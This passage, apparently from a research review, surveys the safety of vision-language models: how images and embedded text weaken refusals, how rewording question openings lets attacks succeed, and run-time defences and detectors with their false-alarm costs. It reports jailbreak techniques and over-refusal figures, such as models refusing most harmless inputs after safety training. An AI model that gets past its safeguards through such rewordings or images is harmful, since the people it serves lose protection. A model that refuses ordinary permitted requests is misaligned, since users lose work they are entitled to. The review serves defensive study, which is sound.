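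So the model may have learned to refuse inputs that look like test questions, perhaps because of their unusual pictures or wording. Giving it harmless requests in the same format, such as a recipe shown as text in an image, would help show whether it refuses because of this resemblance or because it judges a request harmful. The typed requests in the table can't show this because they contain no images.

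Wang and colleagues also argue that the share of refusals in the data matters more than their number. When about 13,000 refusals made up 2% of LLaVA's full instruction-tuning data, attacks succeeded 58.9% of the time on MM-SafetyBench and 99.4% on FigStep. The later fine-tuning did far better with only 2,000 refusals. But raising the share from 2% to 5% gave no improvement, which their explanation doesn't easily account for. Timing may also matter, since the model saw the refusals last in the fine-tuning experiment.

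Including harmful content in the training data still helps. The medical data raised the refusal rate on harmful typed requests only from 75.5% to 82.0%, whereas VLGuard raised it to 96.5%. Neither MM-SafetyBench nor FigStep resembles VLSBench, where the typed question is harmless. A model that has only become less likely to answer could still miss harm that it has to infer from a picture.

### Learning to refuse certain words

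Fine-tuned models can also fail on the kinds of image they were trained on. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that the opening words of VLGuard's questions partly predict whether the right response is an answer or a refusal. One common question word begins more than 80% of the safe questions, and another opening appears only in unsafe ones. A model can therefore reduce its training loss by linking these words to answers and refusals, without learning much about harm.

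To test whether models take this shortcut, the researchers reworded questions to open differently but keep the same meaning. For LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned on VLGuard, a single rewording raised the attack success rate from 0.2% to 24.7%. With three rewordings, counting a success if any one worked, the rate reached 55.0%. Repeated attempts help against any model, and the success rate for the original LLaVA also rose, from 64.3% to 90.3%. But rewordings without the word associated with answering remained ineffective against the fine-tuned model, so repetition alone can't explain its failures.

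The effect on harmless questions was even larger. Starting them with the opening associated with refusal raised the fine-tuned model's refusal rate from 4.5% to 91.8%, while the original model's stayed at 0.4%. The fine-tuned model behaves much like the invented model from earlier, which refuses when certain words appear. Adding more images to the dataset would not fix this if the questions kept the same pattern.

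Chen and colleagues also tested the VLGuard-trained model on SPA-VL, which it had not trained on. The attack success rate fell from 46.4% to 14.3%, but the share of harmless questions it refused rose from 14.7% to 68.7%, so much of what carried over was a general tendency to refuse.

Wang and colleagues found that the details of VLGuard mattered little, but they didn't vary the opening words, so their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with these results. Their medical data might avoid this problem, because they attached refusals to ordinary questions without regard to harm. Running the rewording test on a model trained on that data would show whether it does.

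### Unlearning instead of refusing

Machine unlearning tries to make a model lose a behaviour or some knowledge, so it need not rely on example refusals. Chen and colleagues adapted two methods. One, called RMU, trains the model to replace its internal state for an unsafe input x with a meaningless one, by minimising

‖M(x) − c·v‖²

where M(x) is the state at a chosen layer, v is a random vector and c sets its size. The other method, NPO, makes the model's original harmful responses less likely. Both methods also train on ordinary data to preserve the model's abilities.

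| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attack success | Attack success, three rewordings | Harmless questions refused | Harmless questions refused, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on VLGuard | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Unlearning was far less sensitive to the opening words. However, the model trained with RMU refused only 4.8% of the harmful inputs and gave irrelevant answers to 94.0%. This prevents harm, but someone who asks a dangerous question gets unrelated text with no explanation. The last two columns count only refusals, so they would not show irrelevant answers to harmless questions. Scores on four ordinary visual tests fell by less than two points, which suggests that the problem isn't widespread, but those tests don't focus on harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

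Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, asked whether unlearning on text carries over to images, and the reverse. They studied three models that connect images to the backbone in different ways. Their training objective has three parts:

−0.5 × loss on harmful answers + loss on refusals + penalty for changing ordinary answers

The minus sign makes harmful answers less likely. The second part teaches refusals directly, so their version of unlearning is partly ordinary refusal training.

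Attacks with harmful images succeeded only 0.4% of the time after unlearning on text, but attacks with harmful text succeeded 13.9% of the time in LLaVA-1.5 after unlearning on images. This weaker carry-over from images to text matches Lee and colleagues' finding that refusals learned from images only partly restored refusals of text. It fits less well with Pan and colleagues' finding that VLGuard worked as well on typed text as a text dataset did.

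Unlearning worked almost completely on harmful images, but text in images recovered 58% to 69% of the behaviour it had suppressed. Simple distance from the training data does not easily explain this difference, since a picture of a typed request seems no further from that request than a photograph of the object it mentions. If the photographs came with typed questions that revealed the harm, the model could have refused based on the text alone. Balaji and colleagues interpret the recovery as a sign that the harmful knowledge remained and that training had mainly changed the model's visible behaviour.

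A remedy called CrossInf trains the model to unlearn using either text or images, and uses a small set of examples of the other kind to find the parts of the network that most affect carry-over. It concentrates the unlearning on those parts. In LLaVA-1.5, this lowered the success rate from 13.9% to 1.4%. The developer still needs some examples of both text and images, but trains on only one.

### Training the model further

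Developers and users often fine-tune a finished model for a particular task, which can undo some of its safety training. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on about 1,500 photographs of faces paired with questions and racially stereotyped answers. They tested it on unrelated questions, 250 with everyday pictures and 150 with text alone. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (no sign of misaligned behaviour) to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question.

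The average score was 70.7 with images and 41.2 with text alone, compared with 1.4 for the original model on the image questions. So bad behaviour learned from images spread to unrelated questions, and was more severe when those questions came with images. A developer who tested only text would have underestimated the damage. Fine-tuning on harmless answers afterwards lowered the scores but did not completely remove the behaviour.

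They also found serious damage when only 10% of the training data was harmful, but the score reported for that experiment, 39.12 ± 1.51, needs checking. The paper gives the same score for a different experiment that used entirely harmful data and trained fewer parameters.

The study doesn't show that narrow fine-tuning in general weakens refusal, because its main training data was deliberately harmful, its scores don't measure refusals, and its model answered questions instead of acting as an agent. The experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues are better evidence that even harmless training can weaken refusal.

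It is less clear whether training a model to reason weakens refusal. On CSR-Bench, adding images reduced safety more in the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B than in the ordinary version. But the two versions may differ in other ways, and isolating the effect would require comparing the same model before and after reasoning training.

### Safety training for models that reason

Models that write out their reasoning can still treat text and images differently. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-CoT a short instruction saying that the input was harmful and that the model should refuse. The instruction lowered the attack success rate from 55.6% to zero when the harmful requests were typed, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when they appeared as text in images.

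The instruction had already told the model that the request was harmful, so it is more likely that the model failed to act on that judgement than that it failed to judge the harm. However, the typed requests came without an image, and LLaVA-CoT doesn't use its multimodal reasoning mode without one. The comparison therefore changed the form of the request, the presence of an image and the use of reasoning at once. Adding a blank image to the typed requests would make the comparison fairer.

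Developers also usually want refusals that don't depend on an instruction in the prompt. Several training datasets provide safe reasoning written by a stronger "teacher" model. Yousaf and colleagues found that training on these datasets greatly reduced harmful answers but made over-refusal much worse. They measured over-refusal with harmless inputs that look sensitive, such as a picture of a basketball game with the instruction "Shoot!!"

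| Training for LLaVA-CoT | Attack success | Harmless inputs refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| VLGuard (no reasoning) | 0.5% | 97.4% |
| Think-in-Safety (teacher's reasoning) | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| MSR-Align (teacher's reasoning) | 11.7% | 59.6% |
| Self-Guided Safety Alignment | 1.7% | 55.9% |

They suggest that a model trained to imitate a teacher also copies the teacher's threshold for refusing. In their alternative, Self-Guided Safety Alignment, the model writes its own training examples. It first reasons about a harmful request, then revises that reasoning with guidance about the harm, and finally writes an answer with separate guidance. The last step is necessary because safe reasoning did not reliably lead to a safe answer. This resembles the gap between recognising harmful intent and triggering a refusal, except that here the recognition appears in the model's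 written reasoning.

With the same training inputs, the method reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal compared with Think-in-Safety. It also replaced the teacher's answers to the harmless inputs with the model's own, so the lower over-refusal may come from those answers and not from the self-written refusals. The model still refused over half of the harmless inputs, up from under a third before safety training.

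In *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied images and questions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. In one example, a photograph shows two cleaning products that produce a toxic gas when mixed, and the question is about quantities. A model that calculates the amounts without considering the reaction may give a dangerous answer, even if it reads both labels correctly.

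Their method, SRPO, trains the model on individual steps of its reasoning. At each step of a reference answer, the model generates continuations until it has one that reaches the correct safe answer and one that doesn't. The training loss for that step is

−k × log σ(log P(good) − log P(bad))

where P is the model's probability for each continuation, k sets the strength of the training, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the two continuations are equally likely, the loss is 0.69k. If the good one is nine times as likely, the loss is only 0.11k. The model therefore learns which step led to the danger, whereas a preference between two complete answers would not tell it where the reasoning went wrong.

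Cai and colleagues trained a LLaVA-NeXT model on 4,779 examples and tested it on a separate set of pairs with the same kind of hidden danger as the training examples. The attack success rate fell from 78.9% to 50.4%. The training therefore helped on new images, but the model still gave harmful answers to about half of the pairs.

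## Can refusals be restored, or harm caught, while the model is running?

Safety training needs data and computing power, and it can damage a model's other abilities. Developers can instead leave the weights unchanged and intervene each time the model answers. Some of these defences edit the model's internal state, assuming that the backbone's ability to refuse is intact but an image stops the model from using it. Others check the request, the internal state or the answer for signs of harm, so they can work even when the model would not refuse on its own.

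### Undoing the image's effect on the internal state

Three methods edit the state at the last input token, from which the model begins its answer. Each compares the model's state with and without the image, then removes some of the difference.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, proposed Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation, or CMRM. It measures what a blank image does to the state and subtracts that effect. If h(I, T) is the state for image I and text T, the corrected state is

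h(I, T) − α[h(blank, T) − h(T)]

where α sets the strength and is usually 1. The sample-level version calculates the bracket separately for each request. The dataset-level version uses one direction for all requests, which is faster but slightly less effective.

ShiftDC, from Zou and colleagues, removes less. The model first describes the image in words, and the method takes the state for the request with this description in place of the image. If m is the difference between the two states and s is the direction from harmful to harmless text, the corrected state is

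h(I, T) − [(m·s) / ‖s‖²] s

The subtracted term is the projection of m onto s, the part of the image's effect that makes the request look safer. The rest of m stays, so the model should keep the other information it got from the image.

JRS-Rem, from Wei and colleagues, uses their jailbreak direction d, which has length 1 and points from refused inputs to jailbroken ones. It compares the state with the image to the state for the same text alone:

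Δh = h(I, T) − h(T)

If (Δh·d) / ‖Δh‖ is above 0.2, the method replaces the state with

h(I, T) − (Δh·d) d

The method acts only when a large enough share of the image's effect points towards a jailbreak. It measures that share with a ratio equal to the cosine between the effect and the jailbreak direction.

In this invented example, a state has two coordinates. The first lies along d, and the second holds what the model has learned from the picture.

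| State | Along d | Visual content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request alone | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful request with an image | 4 | 5 |
| After JRS-Rem | 1 | 5 |

The image's effect is (3, 4), which has length 5 and moves the state 3 units along d. The ratio of 3 to 5 is 0.6, so JRS-Rem subtracts (3, 0). If a photograph of a cake moves the state for a harmless request by (0.5, 5), the ratio is about 0.10, so JRS-Rem subtracts nothing.

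CMRM would instead subtract the shift caused by a blank image. If that shift were (2, 1) for the same harmful request, CMRM would move the request from (4, 5) to (2, 4). This would leave a third of the movement towards a jailbreak in place, because that third came from the picture's content, and it would also remove some visual information.

JRS-Rem's formula also means that it can't help against text-only jailbreaks. The correction sets the state's coordinate along d to exactly what it would have been for the text alone. If there is no image, Δh is zero and the method does nothing.

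### Why do results for CMRM differ so much?

Liu and colleagues tested CMRM on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed requests paired with harmless pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate fell from 61.53% to 3.15%, close to the 1.91% they measured for the text alone. Two later studies found much smaller benefits for the same model:

| Study | Safety test | Without CMRM | With CMRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
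| Liu and colleagues | VLSafe, harmful answers | 61.5% | 3.2% |
| Wei and colleagues | HADES, harmful answers | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MM-SafetyBench, refusals | 25.4% | 37.6% |

The choice of test probably explains some of this. VLSafe's pictures are harmless, and a model can answer the requests without them. Blank images raised LLaVA's unsafe rate to 56.87%, almost as much as the original pictures did. Much of the pictures' effect may therefore resemble that of a blank image, which CMRM removes. HADES pictures show harmful content, and Wei and colleagues found that the model's internal state moves further along the jailbreak direction when more of that content is visible. CMRM would not remove that extra movement.

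But the test can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagree about how much CMRM reduces ordinary ability. Both applied the sample-level version to the same LLaVA model and measured its score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Liu and colleagues found that the score fell from 68.0% to 66.1%, while Wei and colleagues found that it fell from 64.0% to 45.2%.

In the later study, models using CMRM also scored very poorly on MME, a test of perception and reasoning. MME asks two questions about each picture, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Each of its 14 parts gives up to 100 points for correct answers and up to 100 more for getting both questions about a picture right. A model that always said "yes" would therefore get 50 points per part, or 700 in total, and random guessing would get about 1,050. With CMRM, LLaVA's score fell from 1,755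 to 680, and the other two models scored 702 and 640. We would expect scores like these from models that had almost stopped using the questions.

An error in the CMRM paper could have caused this. Its derivation adds the text-only state and subtracts the blank-image state, as in the formula above. Its final formula has the opposite sign, so anyone who followed it would add the blank image's effect a second time instead of removing it. The original results fit the correct sign better. With a blank image and α = 1, the correct formula turns the state into the text-only state, and LLaVA's unsafe rate on VLSafe with blank images was 1.24%, close to its text-only rate of 1.91%. Wei and colleagues describe the operation only briefly, so it isn't clear which sign they used.

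The strength of the edit, α, could matter as well. In an example from Liu and colleagues, sample-level CMRM produced a sensible refusal at α = 0.7, but at α = 1 the model replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant. A safety judge would probably accept both answers. The method also edits every layer, and each change carries into the next layer, so small differences in how researchers apply the edits could add up.

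Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler version of CMRM and ShiftDC, which edits a single layer along a direction calculated in advance. This probably put CMRM at a disadvantage, since its inventors found that LLaVA's unsafe rate rose from 4.3% to 16.9% when they edited only layers 5 to 24 instead of all 32. The simpler version also removes much of what distinguishes ShiftDC, which normally describes each image and measures its effect separately. In their results, the two methods' refusal rates differ by at most about 2.5 percentage points across all four models and three groups of tests. The comparison is therefore better evidence about single-layer corrections than about either original method.

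None of this shows that CMRM's original results were wrong, but no single one of these comparisons is enough reason to choose or reject the method. A fair test would run the original code on HADES and also check the model's ordinary ability.

### ShiftDC and JRS-Rem

ShiftDC lowered LLaVA's attack success rate more in plainly harmful scenarios than its overall average suggests. On MM-SafetyBench inputs that combine a picture with text in the image, the rate fell from 70.5% to 43.6% across all 13 scenarios, including the five on politics and professional advice. Averaging only the eight plainly harmful scenarios in Zou and colleagues' results gives a fall from 53.3% to 10.3%. The other five must therefore average about 97% after the correction. Their judge counts any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, so most of the remaining "successes" could be ordinary answers to questions about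 investments or elections.

JRS-Rem did better than ShiftDC in Wei and colleagues' comparison. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on harmful typed requests with related pictures, and scores on MM-Vet, the set of varied visual tasks.

| Defence | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.3% | 80.6% | 32.1 |
| CMRM | 73.8% | 49.2% | 15.3 |
| ShiftDC | 67.2% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
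| JRS-Rem | 12.2% | 12.6% | 31.6 |

JRS-Rem's direction came from 50 refused and 50 jailbroken HADES inputs, which might have given it an advantage on the HADES test. But the researchers left those requests out of the test, and directions from two other datasets did almost as well. On a version of HADES with text added to the pictures, jailbreaks succeeded 13.2% and 13.6% of the time with those two directions, compared with 12.4% for the direction from HADES.

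The threshold of 0.2 seems reasonable. At 0.5, more than half of the HADES attacks still succeeded because the method failed to correct many of them. With no threshold, it stopped only about one more attack in a hundred than at 0.2, but LLaVA's ScienceQA score fell from 64.0% to 59.3%.

Newer models have less to gain on harmful typed requests because few of these attacks succeed to begin with. On typed requests from HADES, the attack success rate fell from 11.1% to 2.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 2.4% to 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The method also lowered Qwen3-VL's ScienceQA score by 1.5 points, so a developer might not think it worthwhile for that model. Both models do much worse on requests whose harm is in the image, so a correction could help more there.

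A correction can help with implicit attacks only if the model detected the harm in the picture. That may be why JRS-Rem stopped far fewer of these attacks in LLaVA than in InternVL-Chat-19B.

JRS-Rem needs two extra passes through the input but no description of the image, so it adds little time to a long answer. It also needs access to the model's internal states, which a company has for its own model and anyone has when running an open one. Customers who can only send requests and read answers cannot use it. Wei and colleagues tested it on models with up to 19 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest current ones.

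They also tested the defence against an attacker who knows exactly how it works and adjusts an image to avoid triggering it. At most 14% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 12% for an attacker who didn't know about the defence. This is encouraging, but the test covered one kind of attack on 100 requests, and a determined attacker would try many kinds.

The ordinary ability tests, MM-Vet, ScienceQA and MME, also contain few harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about cleaning a rifle. A correction towards refusal would be most likely to affect these requests, and a test such as DUAL-Bench would measure how often the model wrongly refuses them.

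### Taking refusal directions from text

JRS-Rem needs examples of harmful requests with images, but D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tried to restore refusals using text alone. They subtracted a model's average state for harmless text that it answered from its average state for harmful text that it refused, and used the difference as a refusal direction. Strengthening this direction made models refuse more harmful images, so refusals learned on text seem to share some of their mechanism with refusals of images.

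However, it also made models refuse many harmless inputs. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of them. The researchers found that images move the model's state along the refusal direction regardless of what they show. This counts against the idea that images make everything look safe, although the two findings come from different models and define the direction differently.

Their solution, called MARS, first estimates the part of the state that comes from having any image at all. It does this by averaging the states for images filled with random colours. Let c be that average and r the refusal direction with length 1. For a new input with state h, MARS calculates

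(h − c)·r

If the result is negative, the model answers as usual. If it is positive, MARS adds a multiple of r to the state before the model produces its first token. The size of this addition is the distance from the centred state to the nearer of two text averages, one for answered requests and one for refused ones.

This strength, which D'Incà and colleagues call adaptive, doesn't depend directly on how far the result is above zero. An input that barely passes the test can get as large a push as one that passes easily, so MARS could push borderline requests too strongly.

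The main test asked models to describe safe and unsafe pictures, so any harm was in the image:

| Model | Unsafe images refused, before | Unsafe images refused, MARS | Safe images refused, MARS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% |

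These are good results for a method that uses no harmful images. Centring is very important, because Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images without it. The results don't settle whether a model should refuse to describe an unsafe picture. A content moderator may need such a description, and describing a picture is different from helping with a crime.

MARS also made Qwen3.5 worse at ordinary questions, and the drop is unexplained. The model's score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The paper describes this as modest over-refusal, but the model lost a quarter of its score. The other four models lost almost nothing, so a developer couldn't safely rely on results from a different model and would have to test MARS on each one.

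### MMAligner builds the correction into the weights

Zhang and colleagues' MMAligner also starts from a refusal direction found in text and tests the same assumption. It is not a run-time defence, because it trains the model to make the correction itself.

The researchers measured how far a state must move before the model refuses by pushing 20 harmless inputs with images along the refusal direction until the model refused each one. They used the median distance, τ, as the refusal boundary. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests lay beyond their own boundary, but only 43% of the same requests with images did. In LLaVA, the shares were 32% and zero.

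They then trained the model on 200 pairs of requests. If δ is how far a harmful input lies beyond the boundary, the loss for that input has two parts:

a × ln(1 + e^(−δ)) + b × [max(0, δ)]²

The first part pushes the input past the boundary, and the second stops it from going too far. With a = b = 1, the sum is smallest when δ is about 0.22, just past the boundary. Further terms keep the states of harmless inputs close to where they were.

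The four models refused an average of 99.8% of MM-SafetyBench requests that were not in the training data, and their scores on MMBench, a general vision test, fell by only about 1%. Without the part that stops inputs from going too far, the models refused every harmful input but lost more general ability.

Zhang and colleagues say that MMAligner reactivates refusals instead of teaching new ones, but the results don't quite fit this. LLaVA refused only 42% of the MM-SafetyBench requests when they were typed, yet after training it refused all of the test requests with images, so something beyond the old text refusals must have changed. Its refusal rate on VLGuard also rose from 8% to 100%. Llama Guard had classified 95% of its original answers there as harmless, so the model may now refuse many requests it could have answered safely.

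MMAligner is meant for requests that have a clear typed equivalent, such as instructions shown as text in an image. It does not cover harm that a user could not express in words.

### Reminding the model while it answers

Another approach, used by AdaShield, is to add an instruction to the user's request telling the model to check for harm. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, AdaShield lowered the success rate of attacks on LLaVA from 77.3% to 28.4% on HADES, but it also lowered LLaVA's ScienceQA score from 64.0% to 39.5%. Zou and colleagues found that such an instruction moves both harmful and harmless inputs towards "unsafe", which would explain why models then refuse ordinary questions.

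Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, propose giving the reminder later and only when it seems necessary. They noticed that models sometimes begin a harmful answer and then warn about it or try to correct themselves, which they call delayed safety awareness. When the researchers allowed two models to give longer answers, signs of refusal appeared increasingly towards the end.

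This pattern is weak evidence by itself, because many answers end with a routine warning whether or not the request is dangerous. *Any-Depth Alignment* provides better evidence, finding that harm becomes easier to detect inside a language model further into its answer. The delay could plausibly matter for images because the model turns some of the picture's content into words as it writes, and the backbone may recognise the danger more easily in that form.

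The reminder consists of four learned vectors, called a soft prompt, that the backbone processes as if they were words. To train them, Tang and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a harmful answer, added the vectors and supplied a refusal as the target. They also trained on harmless answers that continue normally after the vectors. This is close to the remedy Qi and colleagues proposed for shallow alignment, except that only the vectors are trained and the model's weights stay fixed.

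While the model generates text, a small classifier reads its internal state every 16 tokens. If the classifier estimates a probability of harm above 0.9, the system inserts the vectors. The table gives attack success rates, followed by the share of harmless MM-Vet questions that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful tests, before | Harmful tests, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
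| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | 18.2% | 0.3% | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 4.6% |

The method also worked on two test sets where the harm was in the image and the typed text was harmless. For LLaVA, the attack success rate on FigStep fell from 79.7% to 1.4%. The classifier reads the model's state while it answers, so it can respond to harm that the model has just written, even if the typed request showed no sign of it.

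However, the user may have received the start of a harmful answer before the method detects it. A developer could hold back the text until the first few checks are complete. The method also slows generation by about 10%, and each model needs its own vectors and classifier.

AdaShield's results also show the risk of comparing numbers across papers. Zou and colleagues found that it cut the attack success rate against LLaVA on FigStep from 62.4% to 12.4%. Tang and colleagues found almost no effect, with a fall from 79.7% to 78.9%. AdaShield has a fixed version and one that chooses from a pool of instructions. The two groups seem to have used different versions, so they may have tested two rather different defences.

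### Turning the image into words

ECSO, the method from *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, passes text to the backbone rather than trying to repair the model's response to images. The model first answers as usual and judges whether its own answer is safe. If it judges the answer unsafe, it describes the image with the user's request in mind, then answers again using the description in place of the image.

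This works only if the model detects that something is wrong, the description mentions the danger, and the backbone refuses the resulting text. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a weapon and asks how to make it. The backbone may well refuse if the description names the weapon, but if the description is only "a metal object on a table", the second answer could be no safer than the first.

ECSO's trade-off between safety and usefulness depends on whether it keeps its first step, in which the model checks its own answer. Wei and colleagues left out this check and replaced every image with a description. LLaVA's attack success rate on HADES fell from 77.3% to 30.0%, but its MME score also fell, from 1,755 to 1,506, because descriptions omit details. D'Incà and colleagues kept the check. In four of their five models, scores on ordinary questions barely changed, but refusals of unsafe images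 rose by no more than five percentage points. In the fifth, Molmo2, refusals rose from 0.2% to 37.0%.

D'Incà and colleagues blame the check itself, because the model judges its answer without seeing the image. An answer that looks innocent on its own may be harmful in combination with the image. For example, the model can't judge "Yes, mix them in equal parts" without knowing what is in the bottles shown. Including the image in the check would fix this, but the check would then rely on the model's judgement of images, which is the weakness ECSO was meant to avoid.

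Replacing every image with a description still helped when the typed request was harmless. The success rate of these implicit attacks on LLaVA fell from 67.0% to 44.1% on HADES and from 67.2% to 26.8% on MM-SafetyBench. Some of the remaining failures probably come from poor descriptions, and others from a backbone that doesn't refuse even when the danger is stated in words. Reading the image descriptions from the failed cases would show how many had each cause.

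Zhang and colleagues report much worse results, but some are hard to believe. With ECSO, the share of LLaVA's answers on VLGuard that Llama Guard judged harmless fell from 94.8% to 37.0%, though the refusal rate rose. Describing a picture before answering could produce some new harmful answers, but it is unlikely to make most answers harmful. A problem with the implementation or the judging seems more likely.

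### Detecting harm without waiting for a refusal

HiddenDetect checks the model's hidden states for signals related to refusal and flags requests that appear dangerous. It doesn't change the model's answer, so the developer decides what to do with a flagged request. Such a detector can help when the model starts to answer a dangerous request, because a signal too weak to cause a refusal may still be strong enough to detect.

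A runtime defence has little signal to use if the model never connects the picture with danger. LLaVA might process a photograph of a weapon with the question "How do I make this?" much as it would a photograph of a cake with the same question. The signal may also be hard to separate from the effect of including any image. D'Incà and colleagues found that, before centring, the refusal direction barely distinguished safe images from unsafe ones in three recent models. A detector that reads this direction would need a similar correction.

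*The VLLM Safety Paradox* (2024), by Guo and colleagues, takes the simpler approach of screening requests with an existing text safety model before the vision-language model answers. Text-only safety models are widely available, and adding an image doesn't reduce their accuracy because they never process it. A developer can also put one in front of a closed model, where methods that edit internal states can't be used.

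For the same reason, a text-only detector misses harm that appears only in the image. "How do I make this?" is a harmless sentence, however well the detector reads text. The detector could still score very well on tests with visual leakage, such as JailbreakV, but that score wouldn't predict how it would do on VLSBench.

Developers could also give the detector a description of the image or a transcript of any text in it. This should work well for typed instructions shown as an image, since current models read text accurately. It would work less well when a picture and a question are dangerous only in combination, since models tested on CSR-Bench often missed the danger even when a single sentence covered both.

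### How a small false-alarm rate blocks many harmless requests

Detectors often look better in tests than they would in use, because a test may contain as many harmful requests as harmless ones, while in practice harmful requests are likely to be a small minority.

Suppose that a service receives a million requests with images and that one in 1,000 is harmful. A detector catches 98.5% of the harmful ones, so it stops 985 out of 1,000. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests, it also blocks 9,990 of those. For a detection rate R, a false-alarm rate F and a harmful share p, the fraction of blocked requests that are really harmful is

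Rp / [Rp + F(1 − p)]

In this example it is 985 / (985 + 9,990), or about 9%. More than ten harmless requests are blocked for every harmful one.

The detection rate of 98.5% comes from Tang and colleagues' classifier for LLaVA, which they tested on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests. They report that 87.8% of the requests it flagged were harmful. It must therefore have flagged about 394 of the harmful requests and 55 of the harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of nearly 14%. The table shows what different false-alarm rates would mean for the million requests.

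| False-alarm rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 985 | 999 | 50% |
| 1% | 985 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 13.75% | 985 | About 137,000 | 0.7% |

The classifier is the same in Tang and colleagues' test and in the last row. The share of flags that are correct falls from 87.8% to 0.7% only because harmful requests are much rarer in the last row.

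Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more common. An answer of 256 tokens gets 16 checks, and a single alarm flags it. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 15% of harmless answers would be flagged. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would miss more of the harmful answers.

Methods that edit the model's internal state can also wrongly refuse many safe requests. MARS made Qwen3-VL refuse 2.2% of safe images, which would mean about 22,000 wrong refusals per million safe requests. For InternVL3.5, the number would be over 100,000.

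The harm from false alarms depends as much on how the system responds as on how often they occur. When the classifier in the Safety Reminder flags a request, the system only inserts a reminder, which Tang and colleagues trained to let harmless answers continue. If it blocked every flagged request, it could block about one harmless request in seven. With the whole system running, LLaVA refused 4 of the 218 harmless questions in MM-Vet, compared with 1 before. A real service would probably refuse harmless requests more often, because many are harder to recognise as harmless than these questions, but inserting a reminder clearly does less damage than blocking automatically.
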